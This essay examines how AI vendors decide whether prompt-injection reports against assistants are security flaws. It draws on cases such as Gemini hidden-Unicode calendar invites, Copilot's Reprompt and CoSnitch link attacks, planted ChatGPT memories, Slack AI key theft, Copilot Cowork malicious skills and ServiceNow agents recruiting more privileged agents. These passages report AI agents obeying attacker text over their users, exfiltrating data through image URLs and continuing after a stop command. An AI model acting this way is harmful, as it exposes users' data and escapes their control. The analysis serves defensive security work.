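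OpenAI's handling of another Codex report, about a malicious repository that could let code escape the sandbox, is less clear. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by April 6, 2026, but Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed the flaw on April 28 under the "0Day" label, which marks flaws without a fix. A sandbox escape would normally meet the boundary condition. The lack of a fix doesn't show that OpenAI rejected the report, since a company may agree that a flaw is real and still be slow to repair it.

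### Is "social engineering" part of the test?

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, reported that Gemini read Unicode characters that most programs don't display. Cyber Security News describes a demonstration in which the visible prompt asked for five random words, but hidden text made Gemini print "FireTail" instead.

That demonstration could be a self-jailbreak if the person submitting the prompt had added the hidden text. Markopoulos also showed an attack with a separate victim. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes how an attacker can send a calendar invite that displays the title "Meeting" while Gemini reads it as "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organizer's name and the meeting link that Gemini gave the recipient. The attack worked even if the recipient had not accepted the invitation.

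Google declined to treat this as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that someone still has to trick a person into doing something harmful. Google added that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

The word "only" makes this partly a claim about impact. Google did not say hidden text was harmless in every product, and it fixed the Gemini leaks that Tenable found. If Markopoulos had used invisible characters to make Gemini send out the recipient's email, Google's stated reason would not have applied. The decision also fits the rules in force that September fairly well, since a false meeting title does not appear to change the recipient's account or influence a decision about them.

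"Social engineering" is an exception to the victim condition, although the test as worded doesn't exempt harm that results from deceiving the victim. The sender controls the hidden text, and the person harmed is the recipient, not the prompter. The recipient may follow a malicious link or believe that a stranger is a colleague.

Older security practice excludes social engineering mainly when the attacker needs it to gain access. In the calendar attack, however, the sender changes what Gemini tells the recipient before the recipient is deceived, and Gemini's answer makes the deception convincing. Google's later AI bounty accepts some persistent phishing pages on Google-branded sites, so deception can count when Google's product makes it more convincing.

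Google is only partly right that a fix would not help. Removing hidden characters would not stop a stranger from putting a false name or a bad link in an invite's ordinary text, and Gemini might repeat it. But a recipient who opens the calendar can see that suspicious text. With hidden characters, the calendar looks normal and only Gemini's version is false. Removing them would force an attacker to use text the recipient can see. BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique in FireTail's tests.

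TechRadar interpreted Google's answer as placing responsibility on the end user. Google's quoted words don't quite go that far, but in practice the responsibility falls on users if Google changes nothing. Google's position is less persuasive than Microsoft's on trusted folders, because a developer can refuse to trust a folder, while the recipient of an invite sees neither the hidden text nor a request for permission.

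### What published disputes leave out

Researchers are more likely to write about a surprising rejection or an impressive attack than about a routine decision. If a vendor correctly rejects a jailbreak and the reporter moves on, outsiders don't hear about it. Public cases therefore can't show how often a vendor makes mistakes. Five public complaints might mean a vendor wrongly closed five reports out of 20, or five out of 1,000.

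Vendors may be right to refuse many of the reports they receive. Keverenge reports that Google warned in March 2026 about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist. Those reports went to Google's open-source bounty rather than its AI bounty, but a triager who reads many bad reports will probably have less time for an unusual good one. That might help explain a mistaken closure, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave workload as the reason.

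It is also hard to compare companies using public cases. Microsoft publishes CVE entries for many flaws in Copilot, including flaws in its online services, while OpenAI generally doesn't publish them for flaws in its own servers. An outsider who compared the number of CVE entries with the number of complaints in blog posts could conclude that OpenAI rejects more reports than Microsoft, even if both accepted the same share.

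In accounts of rejected reports, the researcher usually describes the attack at length, but the vendor's reasoning may appear only as a quoted sentence or a status such as "not applicable". This makes it easier to establish what an attack could do than why a triager rejected it. Some researchers also sell security products and benefit from attention, which may bias their accounts.

Publicity may change vendors' decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI each corrected a decision after the researchers had published, but outsiders can't tell how many similar reports remain closed because the researchers didn't publish. Measuring consistency would require a random sample of each company's decisions, including uncontroversial ones, with enough detail to answer the four triage questions for every report.

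## When does a finding in one's own session have a victim after all?

A prompt that someone can run only in their own session becomes an attack once a stranger can get it into someone else's. Microsoft's consumer Copilot, for example, can fetch web pages, and whoever runs a website can record any data included in the address that Copilot requests. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses, but *Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, reports that it covered only the first request. When researchers told Copilot to make every request twice, it removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent the phrase on the second.

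Someone who types that prompt into their own chat only sends their own data to a server they chose, so a triager could reasonably close the report as a self-jailbreak. But Varonis also found that a link to Copilot's real website could carry the prompt. Anyone who clicked the link while logged in would become a victim, because the prompt would run in their session and send their data to the attacker. Copilot's weakness was the same in both cases.

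If a Windows flaw combines with something the product does by design to produce a more serious kind of vulnerability, Microsoft's rule is to rate it as the more serious kind. The AI severity table has no such rule, but the reasoning applies equally well to Copilot, which was designed to fill in prompts from links for convenience.

### Who controls what the assistant reads?

An attacker can deliver a prompt in several ways, which differ in how much the attacker controls and what the victim has to do.

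| Delivery route | What the attacker controls | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|
| A link that fills in the prompt | The whole message to the assistant | Clicks the link, and sometimes presses Enter |
| Content the assistant fetches | Text in a web page, document or email | Asks the assistant to read it |
| An instruction saved in memory | A note that the assistant rereads in later chats | Uses the assistant as usual |

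When an attacker puts a prompt in a link, it reaches the model as the user's own message, so training the model to distrust text from web pages doesn't help much. The website has to check whether the user meant to send the prompt.

ChatGPT had this problem too. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes links that submitted a prompt as soon as the page loaded. One such prompt told ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that rule in its memory. Tenable reported the problem in April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to everyone by the end of the month, but Tenable found the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission, based on a browser header that indicates whether a request came from another site.

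When an attack relies on fetched content, the attacker usually has to wait for the victim to ask about the right page or document. Tenable points out that a link can remove this wait by carrying a prompt that makes ChatGPT summarize a malicious page, which then supplies further instructions.

An attacker first needs a link or some fetched content to save an instruction in the assistant's memory, but the harm may come weeks later, in a chat where the victim typed everything themselves. A triager who looks only at that chat would conclude that the assistant was following its user's saved preferences. To find out who wrote the instruction, the triager has to trace the memory back to the session that created it.

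An attacker can also persuade someone to paste in a prompt. That is self-XSS again, and a vendor is much less likely to accept it.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis named the Copilot attack Reprompt. The prompt in the link told Copilot to fetch an address on the attacker's server and follow whatever instructions came back. The server could then request the user's location, everything Copilot had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation, one item at a time. Reading the link would not have revealed what the attacker planned to take. The theft continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab.

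Reprompt met both conditions. The victim's browser submitted the prompt without the victim's knowledge, so the victim was not the prompter. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026) reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the attack in August 2025 and that a patch was in place by January 13, 2026. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but SearchLeak later used the same kind of link against it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, SearchLeak combined the link with two ordinary web flaws.

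Varonis reported another attack on consumer Copilot in December 2025. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that the link's prompt parameter alone only filled in the message box, so the user still had to press Enter. A second, undocumented parameter called "autorun" submitted the prompt automatically. The keystroke matters to the test because someone who reads a prompt and then presses Enter has arguably become the prompter, although many people would press Enter without reading a long prompt. With autorun, the victim had no chance to read the prompt first.

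The researchers learned about autorun from Copilot itself. They asked why a prompt could not run without the user, and followed each refusal with another question. While explaining why automatic execution was impossible, Copilot named the parameter and described the protections that supposedly disabled it. The researchers used what they had learned to build the link, which worked and gave them a way to deliver an attack. If they had reported only the conversation, Microsoft might well have treated it like the extraction of a system prompt, which it does not consider a vulnerability.

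Once the prompt ran, Copilot could search any services the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The prompt then made Copilot encode what it had found, put it in a web address and fetch that address from the attacker's server.

CoSnitch also included a way to plant memories without such a link. The researchers hid instructions in a web page and asked Copilot to summarize it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and saved the attacker's text in the user's permanent memory, where it would stay even if the user changed their password. In one demonstration, the researchers planted a memory that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

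Microsoft patched CoSnitch on August 18, 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it. Varonis had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Notebookcheck reports a critical rating and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. As with SearchLeak, that is higher than Microsoft's table implies for an attack that needs a click.

In its advisory, Microsoft classifies CoSnitch as an information disclosure vulnerability. That fits the stolen email, but it doesn't establish whether Microsoft would have accepted a report from Varonis of the planted memory alone. OpenAI faced almost the same question in 2024.

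### The ChatGPT memory reports

ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and adds them to the context of later chats. In May 2024, Johann Rehberger reported that other people's text could create these memories. His account, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, describes a Google document containing a list of false facts. When a user referred to the document in a chat, each item became a memory. An uploaded image could also add memories, and a prompt injection could delete all of them.

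Web pages were a less reliable way to plant memories. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page but at first refused to use its memory tool. Rehberger sometimes got around this by having the page request an image and a new memory together.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack damaged the integrity of the user's memories and affected every later conversation. Under the victim and trust-boundary test, Rehberger was right. The report didn't show a leak, but it already showed that a stranger could write a document that changed data in the user's account without permission.

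Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* shows that a false memory can deny a user the service even when the attacker learns nothing. Rehberger planted a memory that the user wanted every question answered with a message that ChatGPT was under maintenance. ChatGPT then gave that answer in every new chat until the user found the memory and deleted it.

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that did include a leak. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a website that planted a memory through ChatGPT's macOS app. The memory contained an instruction to add an invisible image to ChatGPT's answers, with the user's data in the image's address. From then on, the app sent the attacker everything the user and ChatGPT wrote, including in new chats.

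OpenAI fixed this leak in September 2024. It had received a report about leaks through image addresses in April 2023 and had added a check to the web version that December, but the macOS app shipped without effective protection. Rehberger wrote that the September fix closed only the leak, and that a website or document could still plant memories. OpenAI hadn't really reversed its first decision, since it continued to allow the false memories.

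A report like Rehberger's first one has a better chance under current rules. Google's AI bounty accepts reports of persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, as SecurityWeek reported in 2025, and a planted memory fits that description well. OpenAI now accepts reports of third-party text that makes a victim's agent perform a harmful action, even if nothing leaks. The Google document might qualify if OpenAI counts saving a false memory as harmful, but the web page might not have met the 50% threshold. Microsoft's table doesn't list memory, so a triager would have to decide whether saving a memory is a privileged action on the user's behalf or a way to influence output. The first reading is better, because the memory is stored in the user's account and the attacker could not have edited it directly.

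Researchers have continued to find ways to plant memories in ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes instructions hidden in comments on popular websites. Tenable first contacted OpenAI about it in December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed it when Tenable published its advisory. In a later attack, Tenable planted a memory that leaked data through Bing links, which ChatGPT's address check allowed. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI patched some of the flaws Tenable found. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a file that planted a similar instruction, and ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each question.

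### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Memories can also bias an assistant's advice without leaking anything. Microsoft (2026) studied links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 distinct prompts designed to put promotional instructions into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products.

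Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also contained whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to save. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

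Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks one of these buttons on a blog and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that planted the memory, and the finance chief's employer signs a contract worth millions.

If the button works, the victim condition holds, because the reader's session runs an instruction the company wrote and the reader later gets biased advice. The reader did click the button, but asked only for a summary. The boundary condition probably holds too. A company may praise itself on its own website, but it has no permission to edit the reader's saved preferences. If the prompt had asked only for a flattering summary and saved nothing, there would still be a victim but no clear boundary, much as with the job applicant's hidden text.

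Yet the eventual harm is entirely in what the assistant tells the reader, which Microsoft normally treats as a content issue, but Microsoft's researchers call the practice an attack and describe the affected assistants as compromised. These positions are compatible if Microsoft's severity table counts the stored memory as an unauthorized change to the account, but Microsoft has not said that it does. Microsoft says it has deployed protections in Copilot and, in several cases, could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

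The study is good evidence that companies are attempting this, but weak evidence of harm. Microsoft counted prompts and companies but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result. It also found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Because the links came from email, the figures do not show how common the buttons are on the web.

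A researcher who sent a vendor one of these buttons would be reporting a single instance of abuse, like one business with suspicious reviews on Google Maps. The researcher would be reporting a flaw the vendor could fix if they described how any website can use a link to save a memory without the user's approval.

### What evidence shows a victim?

A researcher needs two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, to turn a self-jailbreak into a report with a victim. The researcher also needs a way to deliver the attack from the first account to the second, and a resulting change or leak in the second account. In the victim's account, the researcher should do only what an ordinary user would do.

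| Report that a vendor may refuse | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Copilot sends a secret to a website when its user asks twice | A link makes the second account send its own secret to the researcher's server |
| ChatGPT saves a false fact that its user typed | A shared document saves the fact in the second account, and a new chat uses it |
| An assistant praises a company because its user told it to | A button saves the preference in the second account and changes a later recommendation |

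For a leak, the researcher can put a long random string in the victim's mailbox and show that it reaches the attacker's server. A model might invent a convincing medical record, as may have happened in Uzonyi's case, but it is extremely unlikely to invent the right random string. The string also proves the leak without exposing anyone's real data. For a planted memory, the researcher should ask the same question in new chats with and without the memory, since a model's recommendation can change for other reasons.

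Google (2023) asked for something similar when it excluded incorrect outputs that posed no "compelling attack scenario". A delivery route makes the scenario concrete, and the second account shows that the attack works. The same weakness can therefore get different verdicts depending on how much work the reporter has done. This can seem unfair to a researcher who found the weakness first but not the link that made it dangerous.

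### Should a weakness wait for a delivery route?

The practical objection is that vendors will leave known weaknesses in place until somebody finds a way to exploit them, and that person may not report it. ChatGPT's memory supports this. OpenAI knew in May 2024 that strangers' text could plant memories. It closed one leak that September, but Tenable and Radware later combined planted memories with other ways to get data out. Requiring users to approve any memory that came from someone else's text could have made all of these attacks much harder.

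Vendors are also better placed than outsiders to look for routes. Microsoft's engineers could look up the autorun parameter, whereas Varonis had to get it from Copilot. And a vendor can create a route by adding a feature, as Tymshare did when it gave its compiler a new permission.

A triager needs a demonstrated impact to decide what to fix first. Almost any jailbreak might be dangerous in combination with some future flaw, so a vendor that accepted hypothetical routes would have to accept nearly every jailbreak. The surge of AI-written reports has made triage harder. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* says that Google responded in 2026 by cutting its standard Chrome rewards, and now wants short reports with a clear, reproducible demonstration. The Internet Bug Bounty, another reward programme, temporarily paused submissions.

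A vendor can also often tell from the delivery route where to make the repair. If Copilot were trained to resist the wording in one malicious link, attackers could try countless others. Disabling automatic submission blocks every wording delivered by that route, but it doesn't protect users from attacks that arrive by other routes.

A vendor has good reason to withhold a reward until a report demonstrates impact, but that doesn't justify discarding the report. The vendor could keep refused reports and retest them whenever it adds a connector, a memory feature or a new kind of link. Setting aside a report like Rehberger's first one would be especially hard to justify, because it already showed how a stranger could change someone else's account.

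## Who is the victim when several people share an assistant?

The victim and trust-boundary test is easiest to apply when an assistant serves one person, as Maria's did. She typed the requests in her own session, and the assistant worked on her own mail. In a shared deployment, the assistant's conversation, memory, data or credentials serve more than one person. One colleague may write an instruction, another may ask the question that triggers it, and a third may read the answer, so a triager may not find a session that belongs only to the prompter.

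### When one member's jailbreak changes everyone's chat

ChatGPT's group chats put several people and the model in one conversation. OpenAI is retiring the feature and says that since July 9, 2026, users have been unable to start a group chat or join one through an invite link, and existing chats are becoming read-only. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat, so one member could not get it to reveal what it remembered about another. But a member could set custom instructions that shaped ChatGPT's answers to the whole group.

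Suppose one member of a group jailbreaks ChatGPT in front of the others and it insults everyone. The others did not submit the prompt, so they are not prompters, and the insults may upset them. Yet the member could have typed the same insults without ChatGPT. If the others had each added a line to the prompt, they would be co-prompters, and the result would be a group self-jailbreak.

A covert change to the assistant's instructions is worse. Suppose the group is choosing a holiday rental, and a member who owns one of the flats adds a custom instruction to recommend it. The others believe they are getting ChatGPT's own comparison. They didn't write the instruction or agree to it, so it seems wrong to treat them as co-prompters just because they belong to the chat. This case meets the victim condition but not the boundary condition, because the owner used a setting they had access to.

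Shared projects raise the same problem and last longer. A ChatGPT project keeps the chats and files for one piece of work together, and OpenAI says collaborators on a shared project get the same files, instructions and conversation history. Members can add files and instructions, which ChatGPT then uses as context, according to OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT*. A setting called project-only memory stops chats from drawing on conversations outside the project, but it doesn't separate the members from one another.

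Connected apps can bring outside material into a project. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm before an app searches beyond the project. A manager might approve such a search to check a private budget and forget that collaborators can read the chat. If a colleague later asks ChatGPT for the budget, they have probably crossed no boundary, since they could have scrolled up and found it. The budget was exposed because the manager confirmed the search, not because of an attack.

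### Slack AI and the one-person public channel

Colleagues can also share data without sharing a conversation. Slack AI, a feature of the workplace chat service Slack, answers questions using a company's messages. It searches the private channels of the person asking and all public channels, including ones that person never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (August 2024) describes how one member of a workspace could use this search to steal another member's secrets.

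In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel where they were the only member. The attacker created a public channel, also as its only member, and posted an instruction there for answering questions about the key. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. It replied with a fake error message and a link to "reauthenticate". The link pointed to the attacker's server and contained the key in its address, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker.

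Both conditions hold. The attacker wrote the instruction, it ran in the developer's session, and it exposed a key from a channel that the attacker could not open. Slack disagreed at first. Five days after the report, it called the evidence insufficient and replied that every member of a workspace can search its public channels, which was "intended behavior". Slack seems to have thought that the key was public, but only the attacker's message was in a public channel.

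PromptArmor published the attack on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) then described an attacker "with an existing account in the same Slack workspace" who could phish users for certain data in very limited circumstances, and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. By calling this phishing, Slack emphasized the user's click, much as Google did when it dismissed the calendar attack as social engineering. But Slack fixed the flaw, so it evidently accepted that one member of a workspace can be another's victim.

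The attacker may not need an account. Six days before the patch, Slack AI began reading uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor had not tested files but thought hidden text in a PDF was highly likely to work too. An employee who downloaded such a PDF and uploaded it to Slack would have delivered an attack that someone else wrote, and might not have been its victim.

### Skills in Copilot Cowork

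Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 mail, files and chats. Users can give it "skills", files of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), the user uploads an 81-line skill containing five malicious lines. When the user asks for a recap of the week, Cowork follows those lines, collects download links that work for anyone who has them, and hides the links in a Teams message to the user.

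Microsoft told users in its documentation that Cowork asks permission before sending messages. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. When the user opened the message, it loaded images from the attacker's website, and the image addresses contained the download links. The attack worked in all five trials.

PromptArmor called this a design risk, not a specific bug, and published it as a warning to users. It did not report a verdict from Microsoft. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a related flaw, in which a skill's script misused a file-syncing service outside Cowork's sandbox. The service fetched any address the script gave it, so the attacker's server could send commands in and receive the user's mail and files, even after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported this flaw on June 24,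 2026. Microsoft asked for more information a month later and confirmed on August 19 that it had mitigated the flaw.

The two attacks have the same kind of victim and take much the same data, so the result of the test is the same for both. The sandbox flaw was easier to treat as a bug because Microsoft could identify the service that needed repair.

PromptArmor's examples used skills found online, but people can also get skills from colleagues, which they have less reason to distrust. Google advises users of Gemini in Workspace, its office suite, to be careful with shared files from "unknown senders", a description that doesn't cover colleagues. The security company HiddenLayer had earlier misled Gemini through shared Drive documents, and Google classed some of the resulting outputs as intended behaviour.

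### A ticket that borrows an administrator's authority

An agent with strong permissions can be dangerous even if nobody shares a password. ServiceNow sells software for handling companies' IT requests, and its Now Assist agents can read and act on them. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, tested the agents with an administrator and a low-privileged user who could create tickets but not read other people's.

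The low-privileged user wrote a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy another ticket's description into it, and to find other agents if it couldn't do so alone. The administrator then asked a harmless agent that categorized tickets to process it. That agent recruited a more powerful one that could edit records. The other ticket's confidential description then appeared in the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role or emailed records outside the company.

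ServiceNow's access rules barred the low-privileged user from the confidential ticket, and its protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Neither stopped the attack, because the agent was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text the agent reads.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. It clarified its documentation but would not change the product, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Costello partly agreed, and told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

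ServiceNow intended agents to find one another and to use the permissions of the person who starts them. But it is very unlikely to have intended a user to read a ticket that its own access rules closed to that user, so both of the test's conditions hold.

ServiceNow's better argument is that customers control the settings. AppOmni itself says the attack works only if tools can run without supervision. It recommends running privileged tools in a supervised mode, where the user can review each action first, and putting powerful agents in separate teams. But ServiceNow groups agents into teams and makes them discoverable by default, often without the customer noticing, so agents could recruit each other even if the customer had changed no settings.

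Vendors differ on whether a bad default is a flaw. As of March 2025, Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $3,133.70 for insecure defaults, including excessive default permissions. Microsoft's 2026 hacking-event bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded flaws that the company addresses by updating documentation without changing the product, so eligibility depends partly on how Microsoft chooses to fix the flaw. If ServiceNow had run the same bounty, Costello's finding would have been ineligible once the company edited the manual, but eligible if it had changed the default instead.

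### Five colleagues and a salary file

Suppose Ines, Omar, Lucas, Priya and Tom share one agent at work. The company's file system lets only Ines and Omar open the salary file. The agent reads files through its own account, which can open all the team's files, and its system prompt tells it to discuss salaries only with Ines and Omar. All five people can add notes to the agent's memory.

Lucas messages the agent privately, claims to be covering for Omar, and gets the salaries. The victim condition holds because Lucas now knows what Priya earns, even though the attack resembles a self-jailbreak in that Lucas wrote the message and it ran in Lucas's own session. The boundary condition also holds because the file system had barred Lucas from the salary file.

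The verdict changes if Omar asks the same question in the team's channel. Omar is allowed to read the file, but the agent's answer also shows the salaries to three people who should not see them. No attacker is involved. The company should want this fixed, but neither condition covers it unless a colleague could trigger the disclosure on purpose.

**A planted document.** Lucas hides an instruction in some meeting notes, telling the agent to copy the salary file to a folder he can read. When Ines asks the agent to summarize the notes, it copies the file. Both conditions hold for the same reasons as in Maria's planted email, except that here the attacker is a colleague.

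Lucas poisons the agent's shared memory with a false note that the company has frozen raises for Priya's grade. Weeks later, Ines asks the agent whether Priya can have a raise, and it says no. Ines has been misled and Priya may lose money, so the victim condition is met. The boundary condition isn't met, because all five colleagues are allowed to add notes, unlike the strangers who planted memories in ChatGPT. If Lucas's note had told the agent to copy the salary file, the boundary condition would also have been met, as it was for the document.

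### User, team or tenant?

Those verdicts assume that each user is a separate party. A vendor could instead draw the boundary around the team, or around the tenant, meaning the whole company's space within the cloud service. The table shows when an attacker would cross each boundary.

| Case | Boundary at the user | Boundary at the team | Boundary at the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas types a request and reads the salaries | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
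| Lucas's document leaks the salaries to Lucas | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Lucas's false note misleads Ines | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| A document from another department leaks the salaries to its author | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| A supplier's document leaks the salaries to the supplier | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

Under the test as worded, the choice wouldn't change whether any of these findings counts as a security issue, because all five have a victim and meeting one condition is enough. The choice does matter to a vendor that requires both conditions for prompt injection, as Microsoft does. It would also matter to a vendor that took "someone other than the prompter" to mean another customer, because Lucas and Priya would then belong to the same party and only the supplier's attack would count.

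There are reasons to draw the trust boundary around the whole tenant. The vendor's contract is with the company, which hired and can dismiss Lucas. The vendor can't easily know who is meant to see what inside thousands of firms. And employees could leak their employers' secrets long before AI, as PromptArmor acknowledges in its account of Slack.

But the company restricted the salary file because it does not trust every employee with it. A vendor that sells software with separate permissions for each user has offered to enforce them, and an agent that ignores them breaks that commitment. Drawing the boundary around a team makes sense mainly when its members have the same permissions, as in a shared ChatGPT project whose files are open to every collaborator. Otherwise, it is better to draw the boundary around each user. The tenant boundary is still useful for judging severity, since a flaw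 that exposes other companies' data usually puts more people at risk.

### What the vendors' rules cover

Microsoft already considers both boundaries, between customers and between users with different privileges, when it rates ordinary flaws in its online services. It rates missing access controls as Critical if they expose another customer's sensitive data, and as Important if an unprivileged user can reach data meant for a privileged one. In its examples, it rates authentication and injection flaws the same way, as Critical if they allow attacks across tenants and as Important if they let a user gain privileges within one.

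Microsoft's severity table for AI systems does not mention tenants, only "another user", which plainly includes a colleague. A zero-click injection that steals a colleague's data would therefore be Critical, while an ordinary access-control flaw that exposed the same data to the same attacker would be Important. Microsoft may have intended this difference because planted text can spread to many users, but it gives no reason in the table.

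Lucas's typed request could fall under either table. The salary file contains data about Priya, but she can't open it, so it's debatable whether it is "another user's data". The row on unprivileged users fits better and gives a rating of Important. In the hacking-event bounty, an Important access-control flaw could have earned $10,000 and a Critical prompt injection $8,000, so a researcher might have made more money from the typed request than from the planted document, even though Microsoft would rate the request lower.

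Microsoft might also reject the whole example, because the same bounty excluded flaws that depend on how the user configured the product and flaws in user-created agents with an insecure design. The company in the example gave its agent an account that can open everything and relied on a sentence in the system prompt to protect the salaries. Microsoft could fairly hold the company responsible for that, though its argument would be weaker if Microsoft's own product had suggested the setup.

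Google's clearest rules on insiders apply to Google Cloud, its computing service for businesses. The March 2025 version had a separate tier for attackers who already belonged to the victim's organization or project. For the most important products, Google paid $25,000 for read-only access by an attacker with no relationship to the victim, and $13,337 for read access to a project by someone who already belonged to the organization. Google thus treats an insider's attack as a real vulnerability but pays roughly half as much for it.

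Those rules exclude Workspace, so they would not cover a salary file in Google Drive. Drive falls under the AI bounty, which treats it as a flagship product, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Published descriptions of that bounty refer to a victim's account or data without distinguishing colleagues from strangers, so Lucas's planted document should qualify as a leak. The false note is less certain to be covered, because the attacker is one of the five people the memory belongs to, and it's unclear whether such a memory is part of "a victim's" AI environment.

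OpenAI's bounty rules have a similar gap. They cover third-party text that hijacks "a victim's agent", but the shared agent belongs to Lucas as much as to Ines, and Lucas may not count as a third party. The clause on access beyond authorized permissions fits the typed request better because it doesn't depend on who owns the agent. Neither clause clearly covers the false note. A triager would have to decide whether telling Ines that Priya can't have a raise is a harmful action or only a wrong answer.

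### Judging by each person's permissions

A triager could compare what each person obtained with what that person was permitted to have, instead of looking for a single prompter. Lucas obtained the salaries without permission to read them, so it makes no difference who asked the question or whose session ran the instruction. The Slack and ServiceNow attacks meet this version of the boundary condition just as easily.

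A researcher can also demonstrate this with two test accounts in one tenant and a file that only one of them can open. The file's access list is much better evidence than a system prompt. But this approach misses the false note, because Lucas had permission to write it. It also can't settle cases where nobody recorded the permissions.

Products could enforce the same idea, but they have to check the right person's permissions. If the agent used the permissions of whoever was asking, it would refuse Lucas's typed request. It would still follow the instructions in the planted document, because Ines is allowed to open the salary file. Cowork ran with its user's permissions and Now Assist with the administrator's, and both leaked data.

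The rule that David C cites, reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, would stop the planted document. When the agent has text from several people in its context, the rule becomes an intersection:

Files the agent may open = files Ines may open ∩ files Lucas may open

Lucas isn't allowed to open the salary file, so the agent can't open it while Lucas's notes are in its context. Ines can therefore no longer ask the agent to compare the salaries with a hiring plan that Lucas wrote. A stranger isn't allowed to open any of the company's files, so the agent would lose access to every private file once it read a stranger's web page. Few companies would accept that, so in practice somebody would have to approve exceptions.

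The software also needs to check the agent's answers. In the team's channel, the agent should reveal only what all five members may read, which would have caught Omar's careless question. That check alone would not have protected the developer's API key, because only the developer saw Slack AI's answer. The software would also have to treat the website in the link as a reader.

### Tracking who supplied each instruction

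Alternatively, vendors could record where each piece of text came from, and triagers could treat its author as the prompter. Lucas would then be the prompter of both the meeting notes and the false note about raises, and Ines would be the victim of both. This handles the shared memory better than permissions do. It also distinguishes the flat owner who changed a group's custom instructions from the friends who only read the result.

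The record has to come from the software, because the model's citations are unreliable. When Slack AI leaked the API key, it cited only the developer's private channel. The attacker's message was not on the first page of search results either. Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel in another of PromptArmor's tests, in which it displayed a phishing link.

Anthropic has built a limited check of this kind into Claude. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, explains that Claude's tool for fetching web pages opened only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. This kept an attacker from telling Claude to build an address out of private data, but the links in fetched pages left a gap. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited it with a website that offered a link for each letter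 of the alphabet. Claude spelled out its user's name by following the links one by one, and gave away the user's home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap but paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself.

Willison also points out that developers often paste untrusted text into what the software labels a user's message. Anyone relying on a record that labels text only as "user" or "website" would then blame the wrong person. The "user" label is even less useful in a shared channel, where it could mean any of five people, so each message would need its author's name.

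Even a perfect record of the texts in the context would not show which one caused the leak. A triager can test for the cause by removing one text and repeating the request. If the agent leaks the salaries in all five attempts with Lucas's notes and in none without them, the notes are very probably the cause. This test takes more work than reading a log, and the result is less clear when the attack succeeds only occasionally or needs two texts together.

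Knowing who wrote a note also doesn't show what they intended. If Priya had saved the note about frozen raises after misreading a company policy, the record would look just like Lucas's except for the name, and Ines would get the same wrong answer.

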